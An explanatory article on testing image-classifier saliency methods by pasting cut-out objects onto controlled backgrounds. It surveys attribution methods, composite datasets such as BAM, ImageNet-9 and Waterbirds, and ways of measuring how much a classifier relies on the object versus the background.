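# Testing saliency methods with objects pasted onto controlled backgrounds

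## What a heatmap should show about object and background

A saliency method, or attribution method, scores each pixel or region of an image for its importance to a model's output. The scores are usually displayed as a heatmap, with brighter areas for higher scores. People who build image classifiers use heatmaps to look for mistakes in what a classifier has learned. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) mentions models that help doctors with diagnosis as an example. Incorrect heatmaps are hard to catch because nobody can look up which pixels a neural network used. One way around this problem is to use composite images, made by pasting a cut-out object onto a separately chosen background.

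A classifier that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds could do well by recognising either the birds or their backgrounds, because gulls and ducks mostly appear in front of water and woodpeckers mostly appear in front of trees. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a composite dataset, Waterbirds, to study this kind of confusion. If the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a gull on a lake "waterbird", the label alone doesn't show whether it relied on the gull, the lake or both.

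If the classifier relies on the lake, a correct heatmap has high scores on the water and low scores on the gull. The fault then lies with the classifier, though most people would think the heatmap was broken. If the classifier relies on the gull, the scores should be high on the gull and low on the water. If it relies partly on each, the heatmap should highlight both. A method is wrong if it highlights the gull in the same way whichever of the two the classifier relies on.

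### Presence, correlation and reliance

Three facts about the lake are easy to confuse, though none guarantees the next: the lake is in the picture (presence), lakes go with the label "waterbird" in the training set (correlation), and the classifier's output depends on the lake (reliance).

It is easy to add an object to images without making it correlated with their class. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, imagine pasting a dog into every training image of every class. If the classes are scenes, a person would probably notice the dog first, but it does not help distinguish a bedroom from a bamboo forest. If the classifier does not use the dog but the heatmap highlights it, the heatmap gives a false positive explanation: it assigns high importance to something the model does not use.

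It is harder to show that a network does not rely on a feature that correlates with the label. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did this by writing a word at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the training set, the word always matched the picture. In the others, they replaced the right word with a random one with some fixed probability. They trained four networks, one for each noise level, and tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that depended on captions should do badly. For cabs, the networks used the image more than the caption at every noise level, even when the caption was a perfect predictor. For cucumbers, they sometimes used the caption and sometimes the image. No one would have expected this difference from the training-set statistics alone.

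The background correlation is the degree to which the background predicts the label in the training set, so it shows what a classifier could have learned. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs can also predict labels, and the ImageNet-9 dataset from *Noise or Signal* (2020) is used to measure how much classifiers rely on them. Reliance depends on what the classifier actually learned, and an experimenter can measure it without a heatmap by changing a region's content and seeing how much the output changes. If replacing the lake behind the gull with a forest changes the answer to "landbird", the classifier relied on the lake.

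Reliance is what a heatmap should show. A heatmap that tracks presence instead is just a roundabout object detector.

### How the methods compute their scores

A classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ on an image $x$ and answers with the class whose score is highest. The simplest saliency method takes the gradient, which is the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel:

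$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate the gradient saliency map with linear models. If the class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, with the gradient as its weights. They take the absolute value of the gradient and, for colour images, the largest value across the colour channels. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at".

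A tiny change to the lake can have no effect on the output even when removing the lake would change it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, and since $x$ is the only input, it should get all the credit. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero.

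Their remedy is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along the straight path from a baseline image $x'$ (often all black) to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct value. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

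Gradient times input is a related method that needs less computation. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, which in a linear model gives the pixel's contribution to the model's score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that where zero stands for black, every black pixel gets a heatmap value of zero, so the heatmap for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels a value of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero there. Neither method can therefore highlight a pure black cormorant on a bright sea, however much the classifier relies on the bird.

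SmoothGrad itself, the method that gives the paper its name, deals with a different complaint, which is that raw gradient maps look like static. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of about 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

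*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduces guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient computation. A program normally computes a gradient by sending a signal backward through the network's layers. Guided backpropagation sets that signal to zero at any ReLU unit where the unit's input or the arriving signal is negative. The resulting images are crisp but, as Springenberg and colleagues note, are no longer gradients, which makes it harder to say what their values measure.

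Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern in different parts of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight for it, adds up the grids with those weights, and keeps the positive part:

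$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The grid has 14 by 14 cells for two of the standard networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention. A program has to stretch the grid to cover the photograph, and a cell on the gull's outline covers part of the gull and part of the lake.

Perturbation methods change the image instead of using gradients. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes two of them, occlusion and RISE. Occlusion covers each square of the image in turn with a plain patch and records how far the class score falls. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and adds up the masks, weighting each by the classifier's score with that mask in place. LIME, probably the best known perturbation method, hides and shows patches of the image,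 fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs, and uses that model's weights as the heatmap. These methods come closest to measuring reliance as defined above. Their weakness is that the changed images, such as a gull with a grey square over its head, resemble nothing in the training set.

A heatmap also explains only one class score, which matters when the object and background point to different classes. If a classifier uses both the woodpecker and the lake in an image, the water may raise the waterbird score while the woodpecker raises the landbird score, so the two scores should have different heatmaps. Methods also differ in how they treat the sign of an attribution. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues uses absolute values, so positive and negative derivatives look the same, while Grad-CAM discards the negative part. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions when they compared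 methods.

Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which scores concepts rather than pixels. The user defines a concept, such as stripes or dogs, with a set of example images. The concept's score for a class is the share of that class's images for which a small step towards the concept, within the network's internal activations, would raise the network's score for the class.

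### Why ordinary photographs cannot settle the matter

The natural way to check a heatmap is to look at it. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they judged heatmaps by eye because they had no ground truth. One of their criteria was that the highlights should fall on the object, not the background. Selvaraju and colleagues treat locating the target class as one requirement of a good visual explanation. Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to match the object's location.

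For the classifier that relies on the lake, a correct heatmap is bright on the water and fails this check, while a wrong heatmap that is bright on the gull passes. This happens because the check measures agreement with the viewer's idea of what the classifier ought to use.

Measuring how much of a heatmap falls on the object doesn't establish whether the heatmap is correct, because the model may have used the background. A common test draws a box around the object and measures how much of the heatmap falls inside it, while the pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel lands on the object. Li and colleagues state the assumption behind such tests, which is that a well-trained model bases its predictions on the object itself. Sundararajan and colleagues had already described a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also assigned scores to the leaf. The photograph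 doesn't settle whether the method made a mistake or the network did use the leaf, as it may have, since such butterflies sit on leaves.

Other tests damage the highest-scoring pixels and measure the change in the class score. If the heatmap was right, the score should drop sharply, but it may also drop because the damaged image is unlike those the network was trained on. Retraining the network on damaged images addresses this problem, but Yang and Kim object that the retrained network is no longer the model that the heatmap was about. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of damaging the data from those of a faulty model or a faulty attribution method, so they derived integrated gradients from axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. The axioms are sensible, but they can't replace a test. Completeness, for instance,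 fixes the total of the scores but not how much of it should go to the gull and how much to the lake.

### What composites change

In a photograph, the bird and its background come together, but an experimenter making composites can choose which background each cut-out bird is pasted onto. The background predicts the label perfectly if every gull is on a lake and every woodpecker is in a forest, and not at all if both birds appear equally often in each scene. The outline of the cut-out marks which pixels belong to the object, so nobody has to draw a box. The experimenter can also move the same gull from a lake to a forest without changing any of the gull's pixels, and directly measure how much the network's output depends on the background. If the network was trained on composites, the altered image is still the kind of image it trained on.

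The same images can also have two sets of labels. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should matter more in the first network, so a heatmap method that cannot distinguish the two networks has a serious problem. The tests rely only on this relative ground truth, meaning which network the object matters more in, and don't require knowing how much it matters in either.

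Yang and Kim first posted their benchmark, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), in July 2019. They name a caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose conference version appeared in 2018, as the work closest to theirs. Been Kim is an author of both. In the caption experiment, people looked at heatmaps and rated how important the image and the caption seemed to the model. BAM uses objects from photographs, such as dogs and backpacks, instead of captions, and numerical scores instead of human ratings. Researchers still cut out objects to isolate their effect. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places them on backgrounds of plain black, plain white or random noise.

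In a composite image, a dog may float in a bedroom at the wrong size with a hard edge around it, and a network could respond to the edge as well as to the dog. Yang and Kim accept that a saliency method that does well on such images may still do poorly on photographs. But they argue that composites are the easier test, so a method that fails on them is likely to fail on harder images too.

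## How to build the composite images

A composite dataset needs cut-out objects, backgrounds and a rule for pairing them. BAM, its larger version eBAM, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds differ in these choices, partly because only the two BAM sets were designed for testing heatmaps.

### BAM

Yang and Kim took their objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have traced the outline of each object. Their scenes come from MiniPlaces, a collection of small photographs sorted by type of place. The recipe has six steps:

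1. Choose ten object classes, such as backpack, bird and dog, and ten scene classes, such as bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field.
2. Discard every scene photograph that already contains an object from the ten classes.
3. Cut out an object along its outline and rescale it to between a third and a half of the scene image.
4. Paste it at a random position.
5. Repeat until each of the 100 pairings of object and scene has 1,000 images, which makes 100,000 in total.
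6. Give every image two labels, one for the object and one for the scene.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. If some bedrooms already had a dog on the bed, removing the pasted dog would still leave a dog in those images, and a scene classifier might learn to associate dogs with bedrooms.

The dataset's download page, PyPI's *BAM*, lists 90,000 training and 10,000 validation images, and the same numbers of scenes with no object. Each validation image comes with the object's position and a binary mask that is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere.

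Yang and Kim also built ten smaller sets of 10,000 images each, in which the pasted object is always a dog. They call the dog a common feature, meaning an object pasted into all images of one or more classes. The share of classes that contain it is its commonality, $k$. At $k = 0.1$, only the bamboo forests have dogs, so a dog is enough to identify the label. At $k = 0.3$, the bedrooms and corn fields have dogs too, so a dog narrows the ten possible scenes to three. At $k = 1.0$, every scene has a dog, so its presence doesn't help identify the label.

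### eBAM

Li and colleagues worried that results from ten objects and ten scenes would not generalise. They built new composites from all 80 COCO object classes and all 100 MiniPlaces scene classes, and kept BAM's rules for size and position.

Many of the COCO cut-outs were unrecognisable scraps. To filter them, Li and colleagues put each cut-out on a black background and ran Faster R-CNN, an object detector trained on COCO. They kept a cut-out only if the detector gave it the right label with more than 50% confidence, and dropped any class with fewer than 500 cut-outs left, which reduced the 80 classes to 53. They also ran the detector on the scenes and removed any scene in which it found an object with more than 50% confidence. All 100 scene classes remained. The final dataset has 5,300 pairings of an object class with a scene class. Each pairing has nearly 500 training images, for a total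 of 2,646,328, and there are another 378,830 images for validation.

There are too many images to check by hand, but using a detector biases which ones are kept. The remaining objects are those that a neural network can easily recognise without a background. The remaining scenes may also be unusual. For example, beds are one of COCO's categories, so the rule discards bedrooms in which the detector clearly identifies the bed.

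### ImageNet-9

*Noise or Signal* builds its composites from parts of photographs in a single dataset, ImageNet. It groups 370 of ImageNet's narrow classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each photograph must have exactly one bounding box, a rectangle that an annotator drew around the object. The paper uses broad classes because the narrow ones did not have enough photographs with boxes. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

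The builders removed objects in two ways. To get a background with no trace of the object's outline, they deleted the whole bounding box. To get the object itself, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object's pixels from those around it. These pieces give seven altered versions of the original images:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | unchanged | unchanged |
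| ONLY-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| ONLY-BG-T | rectangle filled with tiled background | unchanged |
| NO-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| ONLY-FG | unchanged | black |
| MIXED-SAME | unchanged | from a random image of the same class |
| MIXED-RAND | unchanged | from a random image of a random class |
| MIXED-NEXT | unchanged | from a random image of the next class in the list |

To make a tiled fill, the program finds the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the photograph that lies outside the box. It repeats that strip until it covers the whole image, then copies the part inside the box into the hole. The three MIXED versions take their backgrounds from ONLY-BG-T, so the new object goes onto a scene that already has a patched area.

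The builders dropped images where GrabCut failed, and background-only images where the bounding box covered more than 90% of the picture. They then checked the test set by hand and removed bad cut-outs, as well as backgrounds that still showed the object, such as a second dog with no bounding box. They did not check the training set this way, so some of its cut-outs probably include pieces of the original background.

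### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues took their birds from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and their backgrounds from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the details. Seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. Sagawa and colleagues cut out each bird using the pixel-level mask that CUB provides.

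In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*). The test images come from CUB's official test split. A fifth of the official training photographs serve as the validation set (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024, *ExMap*).

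In the validation and test sets, half of the birds of each type are on land and half on water. People often call these sets balanced, but only the backgrounds are. *SwordBench* (2026) reports 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on matching backgrounds in the test set, so landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, rebuilt the dataset and found that the original script searches for waterbird names within species names. "Western" contains "tern", so the script labels some land species as waterbirds. Correcting this lowers the share of waterbirds from about 23% to 21.1%. The error matters when testing heatmaps because most of the mislabelled birds stand in front of water, so the background matches the wrong label but the bird does not. To reach a low training error, a network has to memorise these species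 or use the water.

The four recipes compare as follows:

| | BAM | eBAM | ImageNet-9 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from | COCO | COCO | ImageNet | CUB |
| Backgrounds from | MiniPlaces | MiniPlaces | ImageNet | Places |
| Classes | 10 objects, 10 scenes | 53 objects, 100 scenes | 9 | 2 bird types, 2 background types |
| Placement | random position, similar size | random position, similar size | as in the photograph | as in the photograph |
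| Does the background predict the object? | no | no | depends on the version | 95% matched in training, 50% in validation and test |
| Masks | traced by people, supplied for validation images | traced by people, filtered by a detector | computed by GrabCut | traced by people |

### Should the background predict the label?

In BAM every object appears equally often in every scene, so a corn field doesn't help a network predict whether the object is a dog or a backpack, and the object doesn't help it predict the scene. Yang and Kim can therefore train an object classifier and a scene classifier on the same images and expect them to rely on different regions.

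But when objects and backgrounds are paired independently, networks learn to rely on the right things, and people mostly use heatmaps because they fear that a network doesn't. Waterbirds correlates the birds with their backgrounds, so a network can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. It may not do so, however, just as the cab classifiers of Kim and colleagues made little use of captions that were always right. Anyone who introduces a correlation therefore has to measure what the network learned from it.

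The builder also chooses how strongly the background correlates with the label. *AIM* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds in which all training birds have the matching background. A network that recognises birds and one that recognises water would both label every training image in that version correctly. In the usual version, 95% of the training birds have the matching background, and only a network that looks at the bird (or memorises the images) can label the other 240 correctly. The 100% version is better for producing a network that relies on the background, while the 95% version is closer to a real dataset, which usually has some exceptions.

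In MIXED-NEXT, the background always comes from the class after the object's, so it predicts the label perfectly even though it shows the wrong class. These backgrounds will mislead a network trained on ordinary photographs, but a network trained on MIXED-NEXT itself could learn the shift and rely on the backgrounds just as heavily.

### Where should the object go?

Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a saliency method that brightened the middle of every image would look good on ordinary photographs. It would also look good on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, where objects keep their original positions, but it would do badly on BAM, which places them at random. Random positions also prevent a network from learning to ignore a particular part of the frame.

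Random positions make the images less realistic, since a backpack can end up on the ceiling. Using the same fixed position for every object is even less realistic, but it makes heatmaps easier to average because the object always covers the same pixels. Kim and colleagues had this advantage because their captions were always at the bottom.

### What should fill a hole?

BAM and Waterbirds avoid part of this problem because they paste objects onto complete scenes, so the original scene already shows the background without the object. ImageNet-9 cuts the object out of its own photograph and has to fill the gap. In any dataset, removing the background and keeping the object leaves an area of the image to fill. BAM fills it with grey, and ImageNet-9 uses black.

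A plain fill is easy to reproduce, but a network can respond to the conspicuous shape of a large black rectangle. Black is an especially poor choice for testing heatmaps, because gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline would leave the rectangle dark even if the network were using its shape.

A network may well use the outline of a removed object. NO-FG images replace the object with a black area of the same shape. A network trained on a larger version of ImageNet-9 labelled 56% of these images correctly, but only 34% of those with a black rectangle instead. Some of the difference may come from the extra background visible around a silhouette, rather than from its shape.

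Tiling avoids both the black area and the outline, though the repeated strip can look odd. An alternative is inpainting, in which a neural network fills the hole with a plausible continuation of the scene. ImageNet-9 does not use inpainting because a network that has learned that flowers often have insects on them might fill a hole in a flower with an insect, putting back the object that was removed.

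Roder and Schweighofer compared several fills while training classifiers to ignore backgrounds. An inpainting network gave the best results, but its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background) was only about 2 percentage points above that of simple fills such as scrambled pixels or the image's average colour. Random noise and a single colour for all images did worst. The masks mattered much more than the fill. Masks that were too large and included some background hardly affected the classifier, but masks that were too small, which leave parts of the bird in the supposed background, made it much worse. In a test of heatmaps, small masks would also cause scoring errors, because a correct highlight on the bird's wing tip would count as a highlight on the background.

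### Cut-out edges

Pasting leaves a visible seam around the object, and a network may do worse on composites just because it has never seen such seams. ImageNet-9 controls for this by comparing MIXED-SAME with MIXED-RAND. Objects in both versions have the same GrabCut edges and the same remnants of their old surroundings, and both versions use backgrounds from other photographs. They differ in whether the new background comes from the object's class, so a difference in accuracy should be due to the background's class.

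Comparing accuracy on the original photographs with accuracy on MIXED-RAND would exaggerate the role of the background. A ResNet-50 trained on the larger version of ImageNet-9 is about 21 percentage points less accurate on MIXED-RAND than on the originals, but it also loses 6 of those points on MIXED-SAME, where the background still comes from an image of the right class.

The control isn't perfect, because a seam can be more visible on one background than on another. A fish with a fringe of blue water around it blends into another underwater scene but stands out in a forest. *How Far Is Too Far?* checked for this directly in a newer dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, by measuring the jump in brightness and colour across the seams in 30,000 composites. It then tested whether these jumps explained why networks do worse when object and background are less alike. Accounting for them barely changed the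 typical rate of decline, from 0.585 to 0.583 percentage points per 100 steps of dissimilarity.

Every image in BAM's main set has a pasted object, so a seam does not help to tell one class from another. But in the smaller sets with dogs, according to PyPI, the scene classes without a dog have no pasted object. At $k = 0.1$, a hard-edged patch therefore identifies a bamboo forest as reliably as a dog does, and a network could learn to look for the edge. Pasting some other object into the remaining nine classes would prevent this, because every class would then have seams.

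### Object size

Cutting an object's bounding box out of a photograph leaves a hole whose size can reveal the object's class. Insects and vehicles, for example, tend to take up different shares of a photograph, so a network that sees only the remaining background can use the size of the hole to guess which one was removed.

*Noise or Signal* tests whether the hole left by a removed object reveals the object's class. A network trained on ONLY-FG, which shows objects on black, should learn nothing about backgrounds, so its accuracy on background-only images should be no better than chance, or 11% with nine classes. Its accuracy is 23.6% when the hole is black and 22.6% when it is tiled. A network trained on MIXED-RAND, where backgrounds are present but uninformative, gets only about 15%, perhaps because size is harder to judge against a busy scene.

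The paper attributes the 23% to the size of the box. I expect the careless cut-outs in the training set also contribute, since they include a little of the background. Either way, a network's accuracy on background-only images overstates how much it can learn from the background.

Because the MIXED versions contain a real object, using them instead of background-only images reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The backgrounds still contain a tiled patch where their original object was. In MIXED-SAME, that original object belonged to the right class, so the size of the patch can still be a clue to the class.

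BAM rescales all objects to a similar size so that the network can learn little from size. The images look wrong, because a backpack takes up about as much of the picture as a much larger object would. Similar sizes also make heatmaps easier to compare across objects, because a method that spreads its highlights over a wide area will cover more of a big object than of a small one.

### Newer recipes

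ImageNet-OOC1k, published in November 2026, uses inpainting supervised by a person. For each source image, an ImageNet photograph that already had an accurate mask, someone selected the area to remove, ran the inpainting network, repeated this if necessary, and kept the background only if it looked right. Fully automatic inpainting had often produced duplicated textures, impossible structures or leftover bits of the object. The dataset contains 1,137 complete backgrounds and 12,321 cut-outs from 918 classes, enough for 14 million pairings.

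Its main addition is a scale of mismatch. ImageNet-9 offers a background of the right class or a wrong one, but a hen looks less out of place in a scene meant for another bird than in one meant for a television. To measure this, the builders took the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ that a trained classifier uses to recognise classes $i$ and $j$, and computed

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

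which is small when the two classes look similar to the classifier. They standardised these values for ten classifiers, averaged them, and used the result to rank all object classes by their distance from the background's original class.

They also placed each object at a random position and tested whether 18 properties, including size, position and the complexity of the outline, changed with the degree of mismatch. The largest correlation was 0.027. Accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points from the best-matched composites to the worst-matched, and by 9.9 points after they accounted for position, size and how difficult each background and cut-out was. The decline is therefore real, but differences between individual images account for about a third of it. The dataset is of limited practical use for BAM's comparisons because the published experiments use only networks that were already trained,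 and its 1,137 backgrounds offer little variety for training an object classifier and a scene classifier.

Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap, from June 2026, removes the need for pixel-level masks. Someone divides a few hundred images into a grid (287 images were enough for Waterbirds) and marks the squares that contain the object. A small network learns from these to find the object in the rest of the training set, an inpainting network completes the backgrounds, and the program pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, with some resizing, shifting and rotation. This works even when every bird in the training set has the matching background. AutoBackSwap was designed to train better classifiers, and its grid is too coarse to score a heatmap near the edge of an object. But it could provide a useful comparison for a heatmap test by training a second network to do the same task while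 relying much less on the background.

Another option is to generate the whole picture. Roder and Schweighofer also test on Spawrious, a 2023 dataset in which a text-to-image model drew four breeds of dog in six kinds of landscape. These pictures have no seams, and the dogs stand on the ground, but they don't allow the exact control that composites do. There is no cut-out to supply a mask, so Roder and Schweighofer had to get one from a segmentation model, and asking for the same dog in a different landscape may produce a different dog.

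Editing only the background of a real photograph with a generative model carries a similar risk, since the edit may also alter the object. Alavi uses the term "false accept" for such an altered image that an automatic checker passes with its old label. In a simulation with a simple linear classifier and otherwise noise-free data, one false accept among 1,000 training examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Neural networks trained on photographs are more complex, but even a harmless-looking change to the bird is a problem for a heatmap test, because if the output changes, the experimenter can't tell whether the new background or the altered bird caused it.

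## How to establish which region the model uses

A network may learn to use the objects even if the background predicts every label in the training set. *Noise or Signal* trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on MIXED-NEXT, where the background always comes from the class after the object's. The network labelled 78.1% of new MIXED-NEXT images correctly. If it had used only the objects, it would have done equally well on any other background. If it had used only the backgrounds, it would have scored about 11% on random backgrounds and close to zero on backgrounds from the object's own class, because it would always have answered with the class before the background's. It scored 53.3% on random backgrounds and 48.5% on backgrounds from the object's own class, so it had learned to use both objects and backgrounds. Nobody could have worked out from the training set how much it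 would use each.

The training method also affects which region the model uses. Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds images in which every bird had the matching background. Ordinary training gave 33.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. An older method that uses bird masks gave 79.1%, starting from the same images.

An experimenter therefore has to measure reliance on the finished network, without using the heatmap that the measurement is supposed to check.

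### Removing the object or the scene

The most direct check is to delete a region and see whether the network still classifies the image correctly. Yang and Kim did this with BAM's object classifier and scene classifier, both ResNet-50s. With ten classes, random guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
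| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two low figures were bound to be near 10%, because BAM puts every object equally often in every scene. Once the dog is removed from a bedroom, nothing in the picture indicates that the label was "dog", so any classifier would have to guess. The high figures are more informative about these particular networks. Since only the pasted object predicts the object label, the object classifier couldn't have reached 91.1% on composites without using the object (or its outline). It does just as well on a grey background, so it doesn't need the scene.

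The object classifier does 2 percentage points better on grey backgrounds than on scenes, which suggests that the scene sometimes interferes. The pasted object also lowers the scene classifier's accuracy by 1.5 points, perhaps because it covers part of the scene. A region that a network doesn't need can still affect its output a little, so a heatmap that gives this region a low but nonzero score isn't necessarily wrong.

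The accuracies also don't determine what score the dog should get. That would take an absolute ground truth, such as "the dog accounts for 80% of this output", and nobody has one for a deep network. This is why Yang and Kim rely on relative ground truth. A method that gives the dog 0.9 in the object classifier and 0.1 in the scene classifier has the right order, and so does one that gives it 0.52 and 0.48. The removal test can't be used to determine which pair is closer to the truth. Yang and Kim also trained a series of scene classifiers in which the dog's usefulness as a clue varies by degrees, but there too they know only the order of the scores the dog should get.

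### Swapping the background

ImageNet-9 replaces the background instead of deleting it. Its main measure, the BG-gap, is the accuracy that a network loses when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class:

$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy on MIXED-SAME} - \text{accuracy on MIXED-RAND}$$

*Noise or Signal* reports results for two ResNet-50s. One was trained on the nine broad classes of IN-9L, the larger version of ImageNet-9, and the other on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes.

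| Test images | Trained on IN-9L | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| MIXED-SAME | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| MIXED-RAND | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| BG-gap | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Background only (tiled) | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The ImageNet and IN-9L networks are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds. They differ mainly on MIXED-SAME, where the IN-9L network gains more from a background that matches the object's class. The BG-gap measures how much the background's class matters to a network, which is what you need to know for a heatmap test, but it doesn't show how well the network recognises objects in strange places.

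It is not clear why the ImageNet network depends less on backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* tested two explanations, but training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

The BG-gap also slightly understates the effect of a wrong background. If the background's class in MIXED-RAND is independent of the object's, about one background in nine matches the object's class by chance. Excluding those images would widen the IN-9L network's gap from 14.3 to about 16 points.

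In *Noise or Signal*, the gap ranged across architectures from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on IN-9L and from 6 to 14 for those trained on ImageNet. More accurate networks generally had smaller gaps, meaning their answers depended less on the background, even though they were better at predicting the class from the background alone.

Training on MIXED-RAND almost eliminates the model's dependence on the background. A network trained on it scored 71.3% with same-class backgrounds and 71.5% with random ones, so its BG-gap is about zero. A network trained on the same number of unaltered photographs scored 73.8% and 53.6%. The MIXED-RAND network was less accurate on ordinary photographs (73.2% instead of 86.0%), presumably because backgrounds help there and it had learned to ignore them.

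For testing heatmaps, this gives two networks that do the same task but rely differently on the regions of the image. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) extends the idea to 48 networks by training six architectures on four versions of ImageNet-9, with two random seeds each. It also records the probability that each network assigns to the true class, which can change even when the predicted class stays the same.

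### From averages to single images

A heatmap explains one image, while the BG-gap is an average over thousands. *Noise or Signal* comes closer to a single-image measure by comparing the network's predictions for each photograph, for the same object on a random background, and for the background alone.

| Category | Whole photograph | Object on random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
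| Background required | right | wrong | right |
| Both required | right | wrong | wrong |
| Background fools | wrong | right | wrong |
| Both fool | wrong | right | right |
| Background irrelevant | right or wrong | same as whole photograph | right or wrong |

For a network trained on the original photographs, about 35% of the images fall into the first two categories. *Noise or Signal* describes these as images that need their background. Only 3% fall into "Background fools".

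The 35% is probably too high, because the test shows the object on a new background, which may mislead the network, rather than by itself. Cutting and pasting also lowers the same network's accuracy by about 12 points when the new background has the right class, so the 35% probably includes some images that the network got wrong because of the cutting and pasting.

*Noise or Signal* also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. This figure measures the worst case, not how often backgrounds usually mislead the network. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects, but most insect backgrounds fooled it far less often, and on random backgrounds the same kind of network is right about three-quarters of the time. The images found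 by such a search could still be useful for testing heatmaps. If the network calls a dog an insect and stops doing so when the background changes, a heatmap for "insect" should highlight the background.

### Newer image classifiers

These results are from 2020, but newer networks also use backgrounds. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) tested three image encoders trained on about 92 million captioned pictures. They froze each encoder, trained a simple classifier on its output using the original ImageNet-9 photographs, and tested the classifier on the altered versions. The BG-gaps work out at 12.1 points for an encoder trained like CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, 11.1 for one trained like Google's SigLIP, and 11.3 for their own encoder, LeVLJEPA. These gaps are not much smaller than the older ResNet-50's 14.3 points.

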